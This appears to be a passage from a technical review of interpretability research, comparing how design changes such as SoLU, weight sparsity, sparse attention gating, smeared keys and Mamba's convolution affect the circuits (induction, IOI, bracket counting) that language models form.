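The indirect evidence is strongest for induction heads, which form both in attention-only models, which have no MLP layers, and in standard models with GELU. Successor heads depend more on MLP layers, since Gould and colleagues' test passes each token through the first one. But the same researchers found successor heads in GPT-2 and Pythia, which use GELU, and in Llama-2, which uses SwiGLU. These model families differ in many other ways, which makes it less likely that successor heads need one particular activation function. There is less evidence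 for name-movers, because the well-studied IOI circuits are in GPT-2 and Pythia, which both use GELU.

MLP layers can also affect heads directly. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 medium that effectively switch heads off by making them attend to the first token. The more a head attends to that token, the less it takes from the others, and the vector it copies from the first token is usually tiny, with a median length 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. When they removed one such neuron's contribution to a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew. If a new activation function changed these neurons, a head could keep its attention pattern on random tokens but be active in different contexts.

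TinyLlama would allow a fairly easy test, since the original, the bilinear copy and the ordinarily fine-tuned copy started with the same heads in the same positions. A researcher could run the usual scoring and ablation tests for induction and successor heads on all three. Small open models trained in matched GELU and SoLU versions would be better for studying whether heads form differently from the start, although they may be too small for IOI.

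### Whether standard models need the change

After SoLU, Anthropic's researchers turned from redesigning neurons to extracting features with a second network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did this with a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. Both approaches assume that ordinary neurons are a poor unit of analysis, but several researchers disputed this in 2026.

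*Zoom In*, which Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire co-wrote, explained polysemantic neurons as a way for networks to fit in more features than they have neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation rested on a misreading of the evidence. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a standard model, have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. The estimate depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata advises against relying on the exact number.

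The 35% figure from 2022 and the later 90% figure are not directly comparable, because the models, tools and criteria all differ. Newer models mostly use SwiGLU, so the change of activation function could itself have helped. Applying the 2026 methods to GPT-2 would show how much of the difference comes from the tools.

A neuron's output can be simpler than the range of text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A rater who saw only the passages that activate this neuron might well have marked it uninterpretable. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but a neuron could still contribute different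 concepts on different occasions.

Circuits made of neurons can also be fairly small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement in an unmodified model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations on each token in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the loss by only 2.9%.

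That model may be unusually favourable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for the same rise in loss. In the dense Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose about twentyfold. A circuit with thousands of neurons is not easy to follow, even if the neurons are readable.

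SoLU's rationale is also in doubt. SoLU models lost performance without the extra LayerNorm and regained it with the LayerNorm, which Elhage and colleagues took as evidence that standard models store more features than they have neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this compression in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. SoLU could hurt performance even if every feature had its own neuron, because two strong features that occur together each lose about half their strength. For example, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (2, 0, 2, 0).

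If the 2026 findings hold up, researchers who want readable neurons can study standard models directly, without having to argue that a SoLU model is representative. Bilinear layers would still be useful because they give an exact formula for a neuron's response to any input, which is more than knowing what the neuron usually does. Readable neurons also don't guarantee that findings transfer from one standard model to another. Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons across models by what activates them and found that 1% to 5% recurred. Matching neurons by what they write to the residual stream might reveal more.

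## Making weights or attention sparse

Even if every neuron in a model had one clear function, a circuit could still be too large to follow, because each neuron may connect to thousands of others. Two methods reduce the number of connections. One holds most weights at zero during training. The other trains a finished model further until each attention head moves information between only a few pairs of tokens. Both produce much smaller circuits, but there is little evidence that standard transformers contain the same ones.

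### Training with few weights

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described the first method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In their sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. Training works like this:

1. The optimiser updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the entries with the largest absolute values survive and the rest go back to zero. Each neuron and each attention channel (one entry of a head's query, key or value vector) keeps at least four, so that fewer of them go permanently silent.
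3. The number of survivors starts at all the weights, falls steadily over the first half of training, and then stays at its target.

The models also differ from GPT-2 in other ways. They were trained on Python code generated by OpenAI's models, with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Most have eight layers, RMSNorm, no position embeddings, and heads with 16 dimensions, compared with 64 in GPT-2. At many points in the network, only the largest quarter of the activations pass through. A separate dense table adjusts the logits based only on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't need to encode which tokens often follow which. Any of these changes could affect a circuit, so showing that sparse weights cause a difference from GPT-2 requires a comparison with a dense model that is otherwise the same.

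Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They hope to build a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3. They also think it plausible that sparse and dense models share recurring circuit patterns. If so, researchers could study sparse models to learn what to look for in dense ones.

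### Pruning a model down to a circuit

The circuits in this work have much smaller parts than the IOI circuit. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues leave the weights alone and learn which nodes to keep. Each node has a parameter that switches it on or off, and a node that is off takes its average value over the training data. The search minimises

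$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c\,k$$

where the first term is the loss on the task, *k* is the number of nodes kept and *c* sets the price of each node. A final search finds the value of *k* that just meets a fixed target loss. Because pruned models tend to be badly calibrated, the procedure also rescales and shifts their logits. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether that step is justified in general.

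The researchers wrote 20 small tasks about Python code, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code.

If circuit size is measured in edges, part of that reduction follows from sparsity itself. When 20 nodes write to 20 others, a dense model has 400 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a few. Counting nodes avoids this problem, and a later replication that did so still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

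### How one model counts brackets

In the bracket-counting task, the model has to close a Python list. A flat list needs one closing bracket and a nested list needs two. The circuit in the sparse model has three main steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a value channel that serves as a bracket detector.
2. A head in layer 2 averages this detector over all the tokens so far and writes the result to entry 1249 of the residual stream. A higher value indicates deeper nesting.
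3. A head in layer 4 reads this entry. If the value is high enough, the head writes to entry 1079, which raises the logit for two closing brackets.

The six channels in this account have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The account leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues argue that these parts are redundant. Layer 3 mostly amplifies the nesting signal. Replacing its contribution with a multiple of layer 2's raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats, while removing it raised the loss by 0.004. So the three steps seem to be a fair summary, although they leave out most of the circuit's edges.

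An average measures depth poorly because it depends on how many other tokens there are. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. A flat list with one opening bracket among 20 tokens averages 0.05. A nested list with two among 20 averages 0.10, but if it grows to 40 tokens, its average also falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat list. Gao and colleagues tested this on the full, unpruned sparse model, and long nested lists made it predict a single bracket. The error followed the activity of entry 1249. They also produced the opposite error by adding a code comment with brackets before a flat list.

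### A failure that dense models share

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. This is the best evidence so far that a circuit from a weight-sparse model applies to ordinary ones. Nearly any method of tracking brackets works on short lists, so two models that both get them right may still use different methods. A method that kept an exact count would not fail as the list grew, so the dense models probably don't keep one either.

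The failure could have other explanations. A dense model might rely mainly on recent tokens and attend too little to the opening brackets in a long list. It might also have learned from its training data that long lists are usually flat. Either would produce the same error without any averaging.

The code comment could separate these explanations. If a dense model averages brackets over the whole context, extra brackets in a comment should make it more likely to close a flat list twice. A model that has only learned that long lists are flat should not make that mistake. Researchers could also look for a direction in the dense model's residual stream that tracks the average, then change the activity along that direction and see whether the prediction changes accordingly. The long-list result alone shows that the models share a weakness and makes a shared algorithm more likely, but it doesn't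 identify the algorithm's steps or the attention heads involved.

The loss on individual tokens is also strongly correlated between sparse and dense models, about as strongly as between dense models trained from different seeds. This correlation shows only that the models tend to predict the same tokens poorly.

Another circuit in the same work tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` onto the token for the value assigned to that variable. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 matches it against that copy and retrieves the value's type. This closely resembles induction, with the layer 4 head acting as the previous-token head and the layer 6 head as the induction head. Gao and colleagues do not draw this comparison, but it suggests that at least one pattern from standard transformers also forms when nearly all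 the weights are zero. Replacing the layer 4 head's contribution with one from a prompt about a differently named variable would test whether the layer 6 head depends on it as an induction head depends on a previous-token head.

### Bridges to a particular dense model

Instead of hoping that a sparse model resembles dense ones, researchers can train it to match one. Gao and colleagues do this with bridges, which are learned maps between the residual streams of the two models at each layer. One map, *f*, converts the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and another, *g*, converts it back. The maps and the sparse model train together, with a penalty for poor translation:

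$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),\, h_i^{s}\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),\, h_i^{d}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{d}$ and $h_i^{s}$ are the residual streams of the dense and sparse models at layer *i*, and NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. Two further penalties apply to runs that switch models partway through. If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes from the translated activity, the prediction should match the dense model's, and likewise in the other direction.

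Gao and colleagues tested bridges on two tasks with four-layer models. For the quotation-mark task, they chose an entry in the sparse model's residual stream that distinguishes single from double quotes. They gave the sparse model a string that opens with a double quote, calculated how the entry would differ for a single quote, and used the bridge to convert that difference into a change for the dense model. Applying that change steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. In the second task, the model has to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. A similar intervention made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

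The intervention shows that the dense model has information about the quotation mark at the corresponding layer, in a direction that affects its output. It does not show how the model computes or later uses that information. Bridges match the streams between layers, so the two models could still work differently within a layer, as Olah's transcoder did when it memorised a repeated input. Gao and colleagues chose both entries by hand and call the results preliminary. A useful control would be to find a direction for the quotation mark using the dense model alone. If changing activity along that direction worked just as well, the sparse circuit would have added little.

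Because the sparse model was trained to imitate its partner, a successful bridge supports conclusions only about that partner. It can't show that sparse models are representative in general.

### Drori's replication

All of this assumes that pruning finds what the sparse model actually does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiments with two-layer models trained on simple children's stories and found reasons to doubt this assumption.

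One task was to continue sentences such as "when mia was at the park" with "she" or "he". Pruning found a circuit of about 10 nodes. Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsense, so that a male name called for "is" and a female name for "when". The full model doesn't do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95% of the new answers right. Choosing which nodes to remove can therefore create a behaviour that the model doesn't have. Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit is about three times as large as the real one, but it is still small enough that researchers could mistake it for a real circuit.

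Pruned circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the models they came from. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit keeps this head but none of its query or key channels, so the head attends evenly to all tokens. The circuit still works because its remaining value channels respond almost only to names. A researcher who read only the circuit would not learn that the full model's head attends to the name.

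Pruning changed the meaning of some nodes. One responds positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the pruned one. Another distinguishes questions from statements only after pruning.

The most worrying result comes from a simplified version of IOI, with sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". No name occurs twice, so the task doesn't require the duplicate detection that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The pronoun has to match the first name. In the prompts that Drori used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer:

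- Use the gender of the first name.
- Use the opposite of the second name's gender.

Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must rely mainly on the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. In many of those 77, the circuit gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender prompts, so pruning had found only the second rule.

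The full model may also use the second rule to some extent, which would help explain why it does slightly worse when the genders match. If so, pruning isolated a real but minor part of the computation, and comparing the resulting circuit with one from a dense model would still be misleading.

### What the pruning problem affects

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. A sparse model could well have simple circuits that a better algorithm would find.

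One cause may be normalization. Pruning makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalization enlarges what is left, and a few small contributions can then determine the answer. When Drori fixed the normalization scales at their full-model values, the circuits became much larger. On same-gender prompts, the circuits did better in a model of width 3,072 but worse in one of width 1,024, so normalization is at most part of the problem.

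Another possible cause is that Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Zero gave smaller circuits in most of Drori's tests, but Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful ones, though this would have taken about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter on Drori's post writes that averages usually gave the smaller circuits "in our experiments", and calls the evidence that nodes change their behaviour very crisp.

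Another reply describes a similar problem in a different kind of circuit search and proposes an adversarial test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an optimiser chooses which of the others to remove to maximise the loss. A circuit that works only because removed nodes happen to cancel one another would fail this test. The optimiser must remove the same nodes for every prompt in a batch, or it could break even a correct circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts.

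The bracket-counting circuit has better support than Drori's IOI circuits, because a surprising prediction based on it held in the unpruned model. The second pronoun rule wrongly implies that the full model will fail when both names have the same gender. Gao and colleagues also found that removing the pruned circuits from the full model ruins its performance on the tasks, although they concede that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. Anyone who wants to carry a pruned circuit over to a dense model therefore has to test it on both the dense model and the sparse model it came from.

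### Overlap between dense and sparse circuits

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained eight-layer models with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs written in the proof language Lean. After reinforcement learning, they directly compared circuits extracted from a dense model with circuits from a model with 75% of its weights at zero, which is mild sparsity compared with Gao and colleagues' models.

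Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. The average was 0.666, about the value for two lists that share eight of their ten heads. But many heads were tied, and the ranking broke ties by head number, which filled both lists with the same low-numbered heads. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

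They also compared sets of connections, grouped by layer, by the kinds of component at each end, and by whether the components also take part in simpler proofs. The overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline.

The result for groups of connections is more informative because it doesn't depend on head numbers, which are arbitrary in separately trained models. But this measure also has trouble identifying matching circuits, since two extractions from the same model overlapped by about 0.8, while random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77 at this level of sparsity. The study is good evidence that the dense and sparse models don't use the same heads, but it leaves open whether they use the same steps. Comparing two dense models with different seeds in the same way would help to interpret the numbers.

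### What individual weights do

If most weights are zero, the remaining ones might be simple enough to describe one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on weights in the MLP layers of two sparse and two dense models. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". They then restored the weight only where a rule applied and calculated

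$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{rule}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{normal}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{removed}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{normal}}}$$

where CE is the loss on ordinary text. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.0001. The recovery is then 0.9. To pass, a rule needs a recovery of at least 0.75, and restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 0.25. It also has to apply to at most half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test averages the score over ten new samples of text and requires it to be reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

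| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. They changed by up to 30 points with the choice of language model, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

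Rules for sparse models are often specific. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, several of which matter for numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also use only nearby tokens, so a weight whose role depends on tokens further back would fail the test.

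Part of the gap arises because dense models have few weights whose removal noticeably changes the loss, and small effects are hard to describe reliably. Width could also contribute. The sparse model's 98% sparsity matches that of Drori's model with a residual stream of 1,024 entries, while the residual stream of Drori's dense model has only 128.

Drori trained the sparse models with bridges to a dense one, although the replication did not use the bridges. If the pair in this test was trained that way, training pushed the two models' residual streams to match, but the sparse model's weights are still much easier to describe than the dense model's. A finding about a single weight in the sparse model then has no obvious counterpart in the dense one, where the same connection may be spread over many weights. A finding about what the residual stream represents is more likely to carry over.

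### Sparse attention through further training

The other method starts with an ordinary model and leaves its weights dense. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every pair of tokens in every head. If $q_i$ is the query at position *i*, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at position *j*, the head's output is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\; \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j, \qquad A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big)$$

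where *d* is the length of the key vectors. The gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns the match between query and key into the probability that it opens. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target. When the loss is under the target, the pressure to close gates grows, and when the loss is over it, the pressure eases. An additional term keeps the predictions close to those of the original model.

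In GPT-2 small, 0.22% of the possible connections between tokens stayed open, with a target loss of 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open, with a target loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original. The GPT-2 experiments used texts of 64 tokens, so an average head moved information between fewer than ten pairs of tokens per text.

The sparse models also had smaller circuits. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 61 heads in GPT-2 and nine in the sparse version. Across IOI and three other comparisons, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components. For each model, Draye and colleagues used whichever of zero or mean ablation gave the smaller circuit, so some of these ratios may compare circuits found with different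 ablation methods.

Some differences follow from the gates themselves. A standard head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add, and often attends to the first token, which becomes an "attention sink", whereas a gated head can close all its gates and write nothing. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer on, while it stays high in the original. Removing LayerNorm, by contrast, left most attention sinks in place.

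### Whether the sparse circuits describe GPT-2

The sparse model started as GPT-2, so its heads can be compared directly with the original's. Draye and colleagues ranked the heads in both versions by their importance for IOI and greater-than, and found that 40% to 50% of the top heads were the same. They don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, which depends on how many heads they counted. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 7% of their members, far less than the reported overlap, but two random sets of 60 would share about 42%, which is within the reported range.

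The comparison of connections between tokens does include a baseline. The open connections in each sparse head overlapped by 5% to 10% with the same number of strongest connections in the original head. The overlap for randomly matched heads was 2% to 5%, so some of the original pattern survives, but most of it doesn't.

Draye and colleagues say they never meant to preserve the original circuit. They think dense models spread their computation too widely, and they want training to reorganise it into simpler paths. On this view, a difference from GPT-2 is evidence that the method works. The aim is reasonable if people will use the sparse model itself. The nine copying heads are therefore a finding about the sparse model, and the 61 heads in GPT-2 still need their own explanation.

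The paper is less careful in its abstract, which presents the results as suggesting that much of the computation in transformer attention is redundant. According to its conclusion, the sparse model reorganised its connections. As in Heimersheim's argument about LayerNorm, a model that has adapted to losing a part may still have needed it before. To show that a connection in GPT-2 is redundant, researchers have to remove it from the original model without retraining.

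One finding from the sparse GPT-2 agrees with work on standard models. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carry 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", while the original model uses more than 40 heads to carry the same share. The five heads choose where to attend using features for both "opposite" and "large", which Draye and colleagues report is consistent with earlier work by Kamath and colleagues on attention in ordinary models. The agreement is qualitative and covers a single prompt, but it concerns a step in the computation and not just the output.

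The circuit comparisons lack a control model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a standard copy of Llama 3.2 1B and a sparse one on 5 billion tokens each, but they compared only how well the two models retrieve information from long texts, not their circuits. The scores on two retrieval tests were almost identical, at 0.918 and 0.925 for the standard copy and 0.919 and 0.922 for the sparse one.

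The control matters more for sparse GPT-2 than it did for GPT-2 without LayerNorm. The listed batch size and number of steps imply that the sparse version trained on about 20 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as Baroni and colleagues used to remove LayerNorm from the same model. Heads in Pythia-160M gained and lost functions over comparable stretches of ordinary training, so this much training could change what some of GPT-2's heads do even without gates. Training a copy with standard attention on the same text for the same number of steps would show how many of the top heads change anyway.

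## When a design change produces a different algorithm

Most modifications that make transformers easier to interpret still let attention read from any earlier token. Other changes alter how information moves between tokens, or which operations a network can perform easily. Several experiments vary one such design choice and then examine the network's mechanism as well as its accuracy.

### Induction in a single layer

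An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads, because each key describes only the token at its own position. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by blending each key with the one before it:

$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

$k_j^h$ is the key of head *h* at position *j*, and $\alpha^h$ is a number that the head learns. The sigmoid σ turns $\alpha^h$ into a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is near 0, each key describes the previous token. In "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the key at "urs" then describes "D", so the query at the second "D" matches it. The values are unchanged, so the head copies "urs". One head therefore does what a previous-token head and an induction head do together.

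Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with these "smeared" keys, along with ordinary models. The one-layer smeared model formed induction heads and suddenly became better at using context, which the ordinary one-layer model never did. In the two-layer smeared model, the improvement came earlier in training than in the ordinary one. Olsson and colleagues had predicted the one-layer result and thought the two-layer one likely, so this is better evidence than the matching timing in their survey of ordinary models. But it comes from single training runs, and they consider it weak evidence about large models.

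The smeared model's induction heads pass the usual behavioural test, but the claim that induction heads depend on previous-token heads is false for the one-layer version, which has no earlier layer to contain such heads.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, found much the same on a recall task. The model reads a list of keys and their values, such as "A 6 I 9 C 7", and then has to give the values of several keys. A one-layer transformer got 2% right. With a short convolution before the query, key and value matrices, it got 99% right. The convolution replaces each token's vector with a learned weighted sum of nearby vectors. Smeared keys are a convolution over two tokens.

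Applying the convolution to either the keys alone or the values alone was enough. The values result is harder to explain because, if the convolution looks only backward, the unchanged keys still don't show which token came before.

### How Mamba moves information

State-space models replace attention with a recurrent memory. In Mamba, a widely studied example, each channel of a layer updates a small state at every token:

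$$h_t = A_t \odot h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

The input at token *t* is $x_t$, the state is $h_t$ and the output is $y_t$. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ controls how it writes the new input into the state, and $C_t$ controls how it reads the state. Mamba computes all three from the current input, while *D* is fixed after training. As in linear attention, the state stays the same size however long the text is.

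In Mamba, a short convolution mixes each token's input with the inputs from the three preceding tokens before passing the result to the state. Information can therefore travel a few tokens through the convolution or any distance through the state. Mamba has no attention heads to score, so researchers look for its circuits by replacing activations at particular layers and positions.

### Induction, one position late

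In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with Pythia-160M, which has the same tokenizer and training data. They used random sequences of the form A B … A, after which the model should predict B. They then replaced activity along chosen routes with activity from a sequence containing a different A or B.

They found this circuit in layer 17 of Mamba's 24 layers:

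1. At the token after B, the convolution combines the vectors of A and B.
2. The layer writes the combination to its state.
3. At the second A, the layer reads the state and raises the logit of B.

Corrupting layer 17's state just before the second A lowered B's logit by 8 to 10, while doing the same to any other layer lowered it by at most about 2. Corrupting what entered the state at the token after B lowered the logit by 9 to 17, while corrupting neighbouring positions had little effect. Corrupting either A's or B's contribution to the convolution lowered B's logit by at least 8.

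A transformer attaches the information about token A to token B. Mamba attaches it one position later, even though it could do so at B, where the convolution already has access to both tokens. Wang and colleagues call this delay "off by one" and do not know why it occurs. A researcher who checked only B's position would miss the circuit in Mamba.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This is fair at the level of abstract steps, since both models associate A with B and later retrieve B by looking for A. But the transformer does this with attention heads in two layers, while Mamba uses two parts of one layer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is qualitative.

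They trained sparse autoencoders on the Mamba and Pythia models and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for a second Pythia model trained from a different seed. Even two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model reached only 0.81. By this measure, changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. Simple features, such as those for a single token, matched best. A similar comparison of individual neurons found almost no matches.

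### Names in Mamba's IOI circuit

The same delay appears in indirect object identification (IOI). In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. Each prompt introduces three people, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then names two of them again in a second sentence, as in "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The model correctly completed about 96% of the prompts with the third name, which is "Lucas" in this example.

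To find the layers that move information between tokens, they replaced the inputs to every layer's convolution with inputs from an altered prompt. They then restored the original inputs one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always chosen first, and every final set also included layer 15. In layer 39, the convolution shifts each name one position forward before the name enters the state.

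Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then tried to replace one name with another inside the model. For each name, they averaged the input to layer 39's state at the token after it. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time.

The averages worked equally well across the first three name positions, but not between those and the two repeated names. Layer 39's convolution covers too few previous tokens to distinguish a repeated name from a new one, so an earlier layer must mark the repetition, or at least that the name is in the second sentence. That layer could be Mamba's counterpart to the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso left the earlier layers for future work. Layer 39 delivers the relevant information to the last token, as name-movers do, but it is still unknown whether Mamba discards the repeated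 name the way GPT-2 does.

### Where the association is stored

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared seven designs on a recall task with one question per text. For example, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" should continue with "3". The experiment used 32 pairs per text, a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values, and mainly two-layer models trained from scratch.

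Their test for induction has three steps:

1. Change the key in the list that matches the question, here the first "C". The model can no longer find the answer.
2. Run the model on the changed text, but restore the original activity at one position, at the point where the second layer receives its input.
3. See whether the right answer recovers.

If restoring the value ("3") works, the first layer has already attached the key to its value, as in induction. If restoring the question's key (the last "C") works, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. If restoring the key in the list works, the second layer performs the entire lookup.

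The table shows the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the widest models. It leaves out H3 and BaseConv, which largely failed.

| Design | Original text | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
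| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Transformers and Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, store the association at the value. The other three designs retrieve the answer in the first layer. One layer is enough for Mamba, which got 96% right with one layer and 91% with two. One-layer transformers and Based models failed.

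Arora and colleagues at first called the one-layer mechanism "direct retrieval" and contrasted it with induction. They revised this after looking inside Mamba's layers. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the first layer's convolution carried information about the key to the token after the value, the same delay Wang and colleagues had found. The convolution makes the association and the state retrieves it, so Mamba also performs a form of induction. The original test missed this because it covered only interactions between layers, and both steps happen within a single layer.

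Whether Mamba uses a different algorithm depends on the level of description. Its abstract steps match the transformer's, but its components, its number of layers and the position of the stored association differ.

### Removing Mamba's convolution

To test whether Mamba needs the convolution, Arora and colleagues trained new models with a convolution over four, three, two or one tokens, or with none. Mamba learned the task when the convolution covered at least two tokens, the minimum needed to include the previous token, and failed otherwise.

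They then designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. A grammar generates strings from a vocabulary of 20 symbols. The last symbol each grammar rule produces is the "parent" of that rule's other symbols, and the model has to name a given symbol's parent. Similarly, in English, "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by" should continue with "John". The distance between a symbol and its parent varies, so a convolution with a short, fixed reach cannot always connect them.

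Ordinary Mamba matched or beat every other design on this task at every width, and it still retrieved the answer within one layer. Arora and colleagues again trained versions with shorter convolutions or none, and applied the restoration test to the best model of each kind. This time Mamba learned the task without its convolution, scoring 93.4% at the largest width, slightly below ordinary Mamba but above Based (92.2%).

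Without its convolution, Mamba learned a different mechanism, two-layer induction like a transformer's, although it had no attention. Restoring activity at the value now recovered most of the lost performance, so the first layer was attaching the key to the value and the second was retrieving that value. Accuracy fell only slightly, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the change.

It is unclear why this happened on only one of the tasks. Arora and colleagues emphasise the distance between key and value, but the second task also used a much smaller vocabulary and twice as many passes through the training data. Some pairings are more common than others, so a model can partly memorise the answers. When the test used only pairings absent from training, the widest transformer's accuracy fell from 96% to 68%. Varying the distance while holding the vocabulary and training fixed would show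 whether distance explains the difference between the tasks.

### Missing ability or poor training

Okpekpe and Orvieto dispute that Mamba needs the convolution for ordinary recall. They found that Mamba succeeds only within a narrow range of learning rates, while two-layer transformers succeed across a wide one. After careful tuning, one-layer Mamba got 99% of answers right with the convolution and 98% without it. They did not trace how the model makes the association without the convolution, so it may use yet another mechanism.

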